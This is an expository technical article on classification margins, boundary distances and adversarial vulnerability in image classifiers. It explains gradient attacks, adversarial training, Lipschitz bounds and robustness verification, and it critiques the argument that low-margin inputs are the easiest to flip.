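# Classification margins and adversarial vulnerability in trained neural networks

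## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes on labelled examples. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The classification margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. A small margin naturally suggests that the answer is fragile.

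Since 2013 researchers have known that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a neural network classify it wrongly, even though a person sees no difference. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) raised the question of whether the inputs that a network classifies by a narrow margin are the ones an adversary can flip, and whether random noise can reveal them. They did so in the closing remarks of *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, a paper on generalisation, which is how well a network does on data absent from its training. They argued that low-margin inputs are more susceptible, and supported this with one measurement of how often random noise changed a network's labels.

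### From pixels to a label

That measurement used CIFAR-10, which is also the most common dataset for testing adversarial attacks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Each image is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and altering the image slightly moves the point a short distance.

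The simplest classifier for such images is linear. It has 3,072 weights for each class, multiplies every pixel value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Doing this for ten classes gives ten scores. A neural network stacks several operations of this kind with a simple nonlinear function between them. With three layers, and leaving out the constants, the calculation is

scores = A₃ σ( A₂ σ( A₁ x ) )

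where x is the image written as a column of 3,072 numbers, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are tables (matrices) of weights, and σ acts on each intermediate number separately. The most popular choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, follow the same scheme but apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly against the others.

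Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for every other class. It labels the image "cat", by a lead of 0.3. If the image changes gradually, all ten scores change, and the "dog" score may eventually equal the "cat" score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal, and a label can change only where an image crosses it. For a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is a flat surface of 3,071 dimensions. For a ReLU network, it consists of many flat pieces that meet at creases, because the network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions of the input space. The lead of 0.3 is a difference between scores, so it does not by itself give the image's distance from the boundary.

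### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers commonly use two norms to measure distance in that space. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, calculated by squaring each of the 3,072 changes, adding the squares and taking the square root. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number, however many others change.

The l2 and l-infinity norms can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite orders. Changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1 has length 1 in both norms. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, or eight brightness steps, has an l-infinity length of about 0.03 but an l2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A claim that one image is closer to the decision boundary than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm is specified.

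The usual perturbation sizes for tests on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes both from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks built to withstand attack, which lists 98 models at the l-infinity size and 20 at the l2 size. Spread evenly over the image, an l2 change of 0.5 moves each value by only a little over two brightness steps.

### Chosen and random changes of the same length

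An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that makes the network output a given wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem generally can't be solved exactly, so they approximated the solution. For every network and image they tested, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term slightly more narrowly, requiring that the attacker be able to choose which wrong label the classifier outputs. The broader definition, which is the one that matters for margins, includes inputs that lead to any wrong label.

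Szegedy and colleagues also compared chosen perturbations with random noise. They trained three small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. Perturbations chosen for each network, averaging about 0.06 per pixel on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, raised the error rate to 100%. With Gaussian noise (independent bell-curve noise on every pixel) of the same average size, the error rate was between 2.2% and 2.6%. These are old networks on an easy task, but the difference between chosen and random perturbations is large. When the researchers raised the noise to a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole brightness range, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

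Simple arithmetic explains most of this vulnerability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that even a linear classifier is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, so the explanation doesn't need to rely on any special property of deep networks. In a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, the difference between the correct class's score and a rival's is a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Suppose, for simplicity, that every weight in this sum is either +0.01 or −0.01.

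- An adversary who may shift each value by 8/255 lowers the values with positive weights and raises the ones with negative weights. Every shift then cuts the lead by 0.01 × 8/255. Each cut is minute, but 3,072 of them add up to 0.96.
- Someone who tosses a coin for each value, and shifts it up or down by the same 8/255, produces a perturbation of exactly the same length in both norms. Its effects mostly cancel. The lead is as likely to grow as to shrink, and the typical change (one standard deviation) is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3072, or about 0.017.

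The chosen perturbation is stronger than a typical random one by a factor of √3072, or about 55. It would easily change the label of an image with a lead of 0.5, while a perturbation with signs set by coin toss would have to fall almost 29 standard deviations from the mean to do the same. Real weights are uneven, which narrows the gap somewhat for sign-by-sign shifts like these, but the gap stays wide as long as a large share of the pixels carry some weight.

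Deep networks are not linear, so the argument needs some assurance that they behave linearly enough over short distances. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supply it for convolutional networks with random, untrained weights. Their network has one output, whose sign is the label. The proof rests on the gradient of that output, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input value changes, which also gives the direction of steepest change. They show that, with high probability, three things hold for a given input:

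- the output is at most some constant a in size;
- the gradient has length at least some constant C;
- within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

Following the gradient downhill from a positive output over that distance therefore lowers the output by at least 2C/3 per unit travelled, or at least 4a/3 in total. This is more than a, so the sign must flip. A slightly longer argument replaces the continuous descent with a single straight step. The distance is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the l2 length of the input and d is the number of input values. For a random linear classifier, a much shorter step would not flip the sign. For example, an image with all 3,072 values at 0.5 has ‖x‖/√d equal to 0.5.

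The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smoothed version of the ReLU. It also does not account for training. Training could in principle remove the problem, but attacks on trained networks show that ordinary training does not. The proof is still useful for understanding margins because the distance 2a/C depends on the steepness of the function around the input as well as the size of the output, which is the lead.

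### Attacks and adversarial training

A gradient-based attack uses the same idea on a real network. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, which costs about as much as one step of training, and moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once, shifting every value by the full allowance ε up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

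x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, this one step gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps and moves the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step takes it outside. Both attacks need access to the network's weights. NIST also catalogues attacks that use only the network's outputs, and attacks that compute the perturbation on a substitute network and then apply it to the target.

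A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the stated distance, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size, so estimates based on attacks can only err by being too high. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

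Adversarial training has held up better. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed perturbed images into training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form as two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the perturbation within the allowed distance that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, researchers perturb each batch of training images with projected gradient descent, then update the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The paper's CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With perturbations of l-infinity size 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, which shows how much an estimate of robust accuracy can depend on the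 strength of the attack.

Those figures are now out of date. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of unaltered images, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy. Even the most robust model misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

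Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Networks trained on randomly perturbed images, with the same maximum change per pixel, still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the kind of noise.

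### Lipschitz constants

Attacks can show that a label is easy to flip, but showing that it is hard to flip requires a limit on how quickly the scores can change, such as the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′, the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at most L times the distance between x and x′. The scores of a network with a small L cannot change much over a short distance in any direction, chosen or random, so a small perturbation cannot flip the label if the top score leads the others by a sufficiently wide margin.

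Computing the smallest valid L for a whole network is hard, but finding an upper bound is easy. Each layer can stretch distances by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix (the matrix's largest singular value), and a ReLU never stretches them. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives a valid L. Szegedy and colleagues calculated these norms for the image network AlexNet and found values between 2.75 and 11 for its eight layers of weights, with a product of about 790,000. The network's output may change much more slowly than this on real images, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum. As Szegedy and colleagues concluded, a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not establish that any exist.

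## Output margin, normalised margin and boundary distance

The cat photograph's lead of 0.3 does not by itself determine the image's distance from the decision boundary, which also depends on how fast the scores change around the image. Researchers use "margin" for both quantities, although *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes them as very different. Running the network once gives the exact lead, but the distance usually has to be estimated because nobody knows how to compute it exactly for a large network in a reasonable time.

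### Margins in units of score

Write f_j(x) for the network's score for class j on input x, and y for the correct class. The output margin is

m(x, y) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x)

where the maximum runs over all classes j other than y. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. Bartlett and colleagues use this signed version.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use a variant of the output margin that they call the logit margin, which is the highest raw score (logit) minus the second highest. It uses the predicted class in place of the correct one, so it is never negative and can be computed for unlabelled images. If the scores are 4.1 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog", both margins are 0.3 when the photograph shows a cat. When it shows a dog, the output margin is −0.3 and the logit margin is still 0.3. The two are equal on every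 image that the network classifies correctly, but a plot of logit margins mixes confident mistakes with confident correct answers.

Scores have no natural unit, so a lead of 0.3 may be large for one network and negligible for another. A normalised margin deals with this by dividing by a measure of the network's scale:

normalised margin = m(x, y) / scale

Bartlett and colleagues divide the output margin by a scale built mainly from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. This scale is the same for every image in a dataset, so dividing by it can make two networks comparable but does not change how the images rank by margin within one network.

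### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the lead of the first class over the second is

g(x) = w · x + b

where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and b the difference between their constants. A change δ to the image changes the lead by w · δ. Among all changes of a given l2 length, the one pointing straight against w lowers the lead the most, by ‖w‖₂ for each unit of length. The boundary distance in l2 is therefore

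d(x) = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the two-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.9) an output margin of 2.4 + 3.6 − 5 = 1. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the boundary distance is 1/5, or 0.2. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.68, 0.74), where the output margin is 2.04 + 2.96 − 5 = 0.

Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten raises the lead to 10 and the length of w to 50, so the boundary distance is still 0.2. The boundary hasn't moved, because 30x₁ + 40x₂ = 50 describes the same line as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. But the softmax, the standard function for converting scores into probabilities, now gives the first class a probability of 99.995% instead of 73%, even though changing the image's classification is no harder than before.

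In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all three weight matrices by ten multiplies every score by 1,000. Every image keeps its predicted label, so every boundary distance stays the same. The product of the spectral norms also grows by a factor of 1,000, so dividing the margin by that product removes the arbitrary scale of the scores. The normalised margin still can't replace the boundary distance, because a deep network's scores change faster around some images than around others, and the margin is divided by the same number for every image.

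### Distance in the last hidden layer

The final layer of most deep classifiers is itself a linear classifier, which works on the outputs of the last hidden layer (the features) instead of on pixels. The linear formula therefore gives an exact distance in the space of features. If the network predicts class i, and w_j is the final layer's weight vector for class j, then the distance from an image's features to the nearest boundary is the smallest value, over all other classes j, of

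( f_i(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose that "truck" comes third behind "cat" and "dog", with a score of 3.5, and that the weight vectors for "cat" and "dog" are 0.5 apart, while those for "cat" and "truck" are 1.5 apart. The distance to the boundary with "dog" is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the distance to the boundary with "truck" is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that if all the weight vectors are equally far from one another, the last-layer distance is the logit margin divided by a constant.

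However, a distance between features isn't a distance between images. If we multiply all the features by ten and divide the final weights by ten, every score stays the same. The last-layer distance grows tenfold, but the network is just as easy to fool by changing pixels.

### Distance in input space

The boundary distance d(x) is the smallest ‖δ‖, in a stated norm, for which the predicted labels at x and x + δ differ. Other papers call it the input margin, the minimum distortion or the robust radius. Some also require every pixel value of the altered image to stay between 0 and 1, which can increase the distance but never reduce it.

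Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose boundary distance is greater than ε, setting aside images at exactly that distance. A misclassified image counts as a failure however far it is from the boundary.

A quick estimate comes from treating the network as linear around the image. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, define an image's local robustness this way: they take the linear function that a ReLU network computes in the region around the image, and find the smallest l2 change that alters the label of that linear function. For the boundary between the predicted class i and a rival j, the estimate is

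( f_i(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖₂

Dividing the output margin by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the image gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the margin may fall faster or more slowly once the image crosses into a neighbouring linear region, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance.

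### Upper bounds from attacks

If a change to an image flips its label, the boundary is no further away than the length of that change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the linear estimate to build an attack that finds such a change. Their algorithm treats the network as linear, estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class, and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary. It then recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. On the networks they tested, the algorithm took fewer than three steps.

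A weak attack can give an upper bound that is far too high. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool's distances with those from the fast gradient sign method, measuring each perturbation's l2 length as a percentage of the image's. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 2.3% with DeepFool and 12% with the sign method. For GoogLeNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, the averages were 0.19% and 4.7%, so the weaker attack made the same network look about 25 times as robust.

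Part of this gap comes from the setup of the comparison. The sign method shifts every pixel equally, which suits l-infinity better than l2, and the comparison used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. In l-infinity, the gap for the CIFAR-10 network shrank to a factor of three, which is still enough to mislead. When that network was trained further on images from the sign method, measuring robustness with the same method exaggerated the benefit and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which DeepFool detected.

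DeepFool does not always find the shortest perturbation. The shortest perturbation in l2 must meet a smooth boundary at a right angle, since otherwise a slightly different direction would reach the boundary in a shorter distance. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that DeepFool's perturbations often do not meet the boundary at a right angle.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured such shortfalls in *AttackBench*, the most extensive comparison of attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they took the shortest successful perturbation from any attack as the best available estimate of the true distance. They scored each attack by how closely it matched these best distances over the whole range of perturbation sizes, with 100% for a perfect match.

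| Attack on CIFAR-10 networks | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | l2 | 92.9% |
| DeepFool (two implementations) | l2 | 40.6% and 32.3% |
| APGD, targeted version | l-infinity | 97.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method | l-infinity | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | l-infinity | 46.8% |

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, whereas DDN and APGD keep searching for shorter perturbations. The implementation also affects the score. In the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and another library's version scored about 26%, because that library starts the search from five random points instead of one and uses up the allowance too early. No attack scored 100%, which is a good reason to run several and keep the shortest perturbation for each image.

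Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distance from each of 10,000 test images to the decision boundary using FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. To check the estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated l-infinity distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average across their CIFAR-10 networks. This agreement is encouraging, but both figures come from attacks and could be wrong in the same direction.

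### Lower bounds from certificates

Establishing a lower bound on the boundary distance requires proving that no change up to a certain size changes the label. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) defines a certified lower bound as a radius, smaller than the exact boundary distance, within which the label provably stays the same.

The simplest certificate divides the output margin by its Lipschitz constant. With a constant near the 790,000 that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, a margin of 0.3 certifies a distance of less than a millionth. Better certificates have to track whether each ReLU is on (passing its input along) or off (giving zero). If no ReLU switches between the two, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues,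 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Approximating the distance is also hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an l1 lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons.

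Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, splits the problem into on and off cases only where necessary. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Reluplex could still take several hours to find the exact distance for one input to a network with 300 neurons and five input dimensions.

On very small networks, exact distances show how much a good attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They took ten images and, for each of the nine wrong labels, ran a strong attack to get an upper bound on the distance to that label. They then used Reluplex to check whether any adversarial example existed within half that distance, and continued by binary search until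 the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.001 apart. In l-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the exact average was 0.038.

However, the error was uneven. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the one the attack found, and an attack that badly overestimated an image's distance for one wrong label tended to do the same for others. Attack-based distances can therefore rank images incorrectly by distance, even when the average is nearly right.

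Faster verifiers approximate the network by replacing each ReLU with looser constraints, which allow all of the ReLU's input-output pairs and some others. If the label can't change under these constraints, it can't change in the network. This gives a lower bound on the boundary distance, but the bound may be much too low. In one comparison on small MNIST networks, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that the best certified l-infinity bound was less than half the exact distance, and the gap widened with depth.

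The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share that survives every attack is an upper bound (*Cascading Robustness Verification*, 2026). The gap between these bounds can still be wide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided on six networks trained to make certification easier, with up to 1,000 seconds for each test image. For one CIFAR-10 network and an l-infinity size of 2/255, it certified 60.28% of the images and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

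At 8/255 the interval for another of these networks is narrow, from 35.49% to 36.83%, but that network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey scores about twice as high at the same perturbation size, but that score was measured by attack, so it is only an upper bound. The competition also includes a benchmark with planted adversarial examples that are hard to find with projected gradient descent, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a network as safe.

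### Distances in different norms

The norm in the denominator of the linear formula depends on how the change is measured. It is the l2 norm of w for l2 distance and the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, for l-infinity distance. The l1 norm appears because an adversary who can shift every pixel by up to a given amount can change the output by up to that amount times the l1 norm. In the two-pixel example, the l-infinity distance is 1/(3 + 4), or about 0.14.

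The choice of norm can decide whether an image counts as robust. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of ±0.01, so an image with a lead of 0.5 has an l2 distance of 0.5/0.554, or 0.90, and passes the usual l2 test at size 0.5. Its l-infinity distance is 0.5/30.72, or about 4/255, so it fails the usual l-infinity test at size 8/255.

The two norms can also rank images differently in a deep network, because the gradient varies from image to image. In a two-class linear classifier they always give the same ranking, because w is the same everywhere. Here are two images, again with two pixels each, in regions where the lead has different gradients. Suppose the network is linear between each image and the boundary.

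| | Lead | Gradient of the lead | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.0 | (5, 0) | 1.0/5 = 0.20 | 1.0/5 = 0.20 |
| Image B | 1.2 | (3, 4) | 1.2/5 = 0.24 | 1.2/7 ≈ 0.17 |

Image A is closer to the boundary in l2, and image B is closer in l-infinity. The output margin doesn't depend on the choice of norm, so it can match at most one of these two orders, and here it matches l2. With 3,072 pixel values, the two distances can differ much more. Under the same linear assumption, an image's l2 distance can be anything from 1 to about 55 times its l-infinity distance, depending on whether the lead responds to a single value or equally to all of them.

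## The argument that a small margin makes a label easy to flip

Bartlett and colleagues discuss adversarial examples in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They equate an input's margin with how far it must move before the network labels it differently, and conclude that low-margin inputs are more susceptible to adversarial noise than high-margin ones. As evidence, they report that random noise flipped labels more often among the 100 lowest-margin CIFAR-10 inputs than among high-margin inputs.

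If "margin" means distance to the boundary, the argument's premise is a definition and its conclusion follows immediately. An adversary who can change an image by any length up to ε can flip the labels of only those images whose boundary distance is less than ε. As ε grows, the images closest to the boundary become vulnerable first.

However, the same paper's introduction defines the margin as a difference of scores, which is the output margin, not a distance. Because misclassified images have negative output margins, ranking by output margin puts the network's most confident mistakes at the bottom, although their labels may be hard to flip. Later papers such as *MMA Training* (2018) and *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) use the unqualified word "margin" only for the boundary distance.

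The argument therefore works only if images with smaller output margins also lie closer to the decision boundary.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

A Lipschitz constant provides part of this link. Suppose that a network has Lipschitz constant L in l2, so that changing an image by length r moves its list of scores by at most Lr. Let the correct class's score fall by a while the highest rival score rises by b. Then a² + b² is at most (Lr)², and the output margin falls by a + b. This sum is largest when a and b both equal Lr/√2, so the margin falls by at most √2 · Lr. The label cannot change until the margin has fallen to zero, which gives

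d(x) ≥ m(x, y) / (√2 · L)

for any correctly classified image. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this for any number of classes, including the case where a different rival takes over the second place along the way. The 2017 paper comes close to the same result. In an appendix, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the margin changes by at most twice the change in the scores, which would give the slightly weaker bound m/(2L), but they use this only in their work on generalisation.

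With L = 2, an output margin of 3 guarantees that no l2 change shorter than 1.06 flips the label. An output margin of 0.3 guarantees this only for changes shorter than 0.106, but the smallest change that flips the label could still have length 5. A small margin therefore doesn't prove that a label is easy to flip, although a large margin with a small L does prove that the image is robust.

Rearranging the inequality shows that an image whose label flips within distance r has an output margin of at most √2 · Lr. Very vulnerable images must therefore have fairly small margins. The 2017 argument relies on the converse, that images with small margins are vulnerable. Proving this would require a lower bound on how fast the margin falls in some direction, but a Lipschitz constant gives only an upper bound. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem includes such a lower bound, but for networks with random weights.

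*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) detects adversarial examples using the implication that does hold, that an image close to the boundary must have a small lead. If an adversary flips a label with a change of length r, the altered image lies within r of the boundary, so a detector can catch every such image by refusing all inputs with a small enough lead. But unaltered images can have small leads too. For a CIFAR-10 network, with r set to 0.5 in the l2 norm, one version of the detector refused 93.6% of unaltered images. After adversarial training of the network, it refused 32.2%.

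As the AlexNet figure suggested, computed Lipschitz bounds can be far too large to give a useful guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the problem on a small convolutional network for images of 28 by 28 pixels. After ordinary training, the median guaranteed distance was 0.012, while the median distance that DeepFool found was 0.97, about 80 times as long. They divided this gap into three estimated factors:

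- 39.9 from overestimating the network's Lipschitz constant;
- 1.13 from using one constant for the whole input space instead of a separate one for the surroundings of each image;
- 1.82 from the remaining difference between the local guarantee and DeepFool's distance.

The factor of 1.13 favours the 2017 argument. In this network, the steepest slope near an image was typically almost as steep as the steepest slope found anywhere, so dividing every margin by the same number gave nearly the same result as dividing each by its own local slope. But this was one small network, and the researchers could estimate both slopes only by searching for large gradients. The steepest slope near an image can also differ from the slope along its shortest path to the boundary.

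### The first-order estimate

A Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope, but the distance of a particular image depends on the slope around that image. Write s(x) for the image's local sensitivity, which is the norm of the output margin's gradient. The linear estimate that DeepFool applies repeatedly is then

d(x) ≈ m(x) / s(x)

*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) calls the ratio the gradient-normalised margin, and adds about one millionth to the denominator to keep the ratio finite where the gradient vanishes. The estimate is of little use there, because the slope at the image does not indicate the slope further out.

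Suppose that input A has an output margin of 2 and a local sensitivity of 20, and input B has an output margin of 1 and a local sensitivity of 2. A is then about 2/20 = 0.1 from the decision boundary, and B is about 1/2 = 0.5 from it. An adversary who can move an input by up to 0.25 can flip A's label but not B's, although B has the smaller margin.

A network with two ReLUs can produce exactly these numbers. Let the input be a single number t, and let the lead of class one over class two be

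g(t) = 20 · ReLU(t) − 2 · ReLU(−t)

The boundary is at t = 0. The lead has a slope of 20 to the right of it and 2 to the left. A is at t = 0.1 and belongs to class one, and B is at t = −0.5 and belongs to class two. The network classifies both correctly. A has an output margin of 2 and is 0.1 from the boundary, while B has an output margin of 1 and is 0.5 from the boundary.

The lead never changes by more than 20 per unit of distance, so the Lipschitz guarantee is 2/20 = 0.1 for A and 1/20 = 0.05 for B. This is the exact distance to the boundary for A but ten times too low for B, and it puts the two in the wrong order. Dividing both leads by any other single constant, including the scale that Bartlett and colleagues use for their normalised margin, would give the same wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues show more generally that a network can satisfy a Lipschitz condition and still give a larger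 output margin to the input nearer the boundary.

Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the change. *Neural Expansion* (2026) proves a lower bound on the distance to a label change along any single direction u, a vector of length 1:

distance along u ≥ ( m(x) − e ) / ‖J u‖₁

Here J u lists the rates at which the scores change along u, and e bounds the error of the linear approximation. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the last hidden layer typically responded noticeably in only 10 to 15 independent directions, and that more than 99.5% of its sensitivity values (the singular values of its derivative matrix) were effectively zero. An image has one output margin, but it can therefore be near the boundary in a few directions and far from it in most others. The boundary distance is the shortest of these distances, so an adversary benefits from the most sensitive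 directions even if they are rare.

### Changing the margins without moving the boundary

The problem is not limited to unusual networks. If we multiply all of any classifier's scores for an image x by a positive number c(x), which may vary smoothly from one image to another, the highest score stays the highest and every image keeps its label. The decision boundary and every image's distance to it, in any norm, therefore stay the same, as does robust accuracy at every perturbation size.

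Multiplying a classifier's outputs at each input x by a positive factor c(x) leaves every label unchanged but changes the output margin from m(x) to c(x) · m(x). If c is 1 at input A and 4 at input B, margins of 2 and 1 become 2 and 4, so B now has the larger margin. For any finite set of correctly classified images, c can be chosen to put the output margins in any order. Two classifiers can therefore give every possible image the same label, and be equally easy to attack, while ranking the images in such a set by output margin in opposite orders.

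Dividing by the network's scale cannot undo this, because c differs between images. Dividing by local sensitivity does better, although not perfectly. The gradient of the new margin is

c(x) · ∇m(x) + m(x) · ∇c(x)

If c is nearly constant around the image, the second term is negligible and c cancels from the ratio of margin to sensitivity, but if c changes quickly, the estimated distance changes even though the true distance does not.

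Training on a particular loss selects particular scores, not an arbitrary c, and these scores might track distance well. This is a reasonable defence of the 2017 argument, but it makes the argument an empirical claim about trained networks. The claim has some support, since Ngnawé and colleagues found that the two rankings agree fairly well in most of the adversarially trained networks they tested.

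### Gradient norms and the size of the image

Local sensitivity was already central to research on why networks are vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, studied the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. To a first approximation, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the norm of this gradient, using the l2 norm for l2 perturbations and the l1 norm for l-infinity ones.

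The loss gradient is related to local sensitivity but is not the same thing. With two classes, the standard loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the output margin, and the length of its gradient is

(1 − p) · s(x)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that is 99.9% confident in a correct label has a loss gradient only a thousandth as long as the margin's gradient. The loss can therefore look flat around an image where the margin is steep.

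Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one design, using several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training at different strengths. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, limiting changes to 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with larger average loss gradients were more vulnerable, and the results for all the training methods fell almost on a single curve. This is strong evidence that sensitivity matters, but it compares whole networks, whereas the 2017 argument is about which images within a network are the most vulnerable.

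They also explained why sensitivity might grow with the number of input values, d. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, the effect of an l-infinity perturbation grows in proportion to d if the weights keep the same size. But standard methods for setting a network's initial random weights make them smaller when there are more inputs, with a typical size of about 1/√d. A perturbation that shifts each of the d values by ε in the worst direction then changes the output by about

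d · ε · 1/√d = ε√d

The result is the same in l2 if the average change per pixel stays the same. The l2 length of the gradient no longer depends on d, but a perturbation of ε per value has length ε√d.

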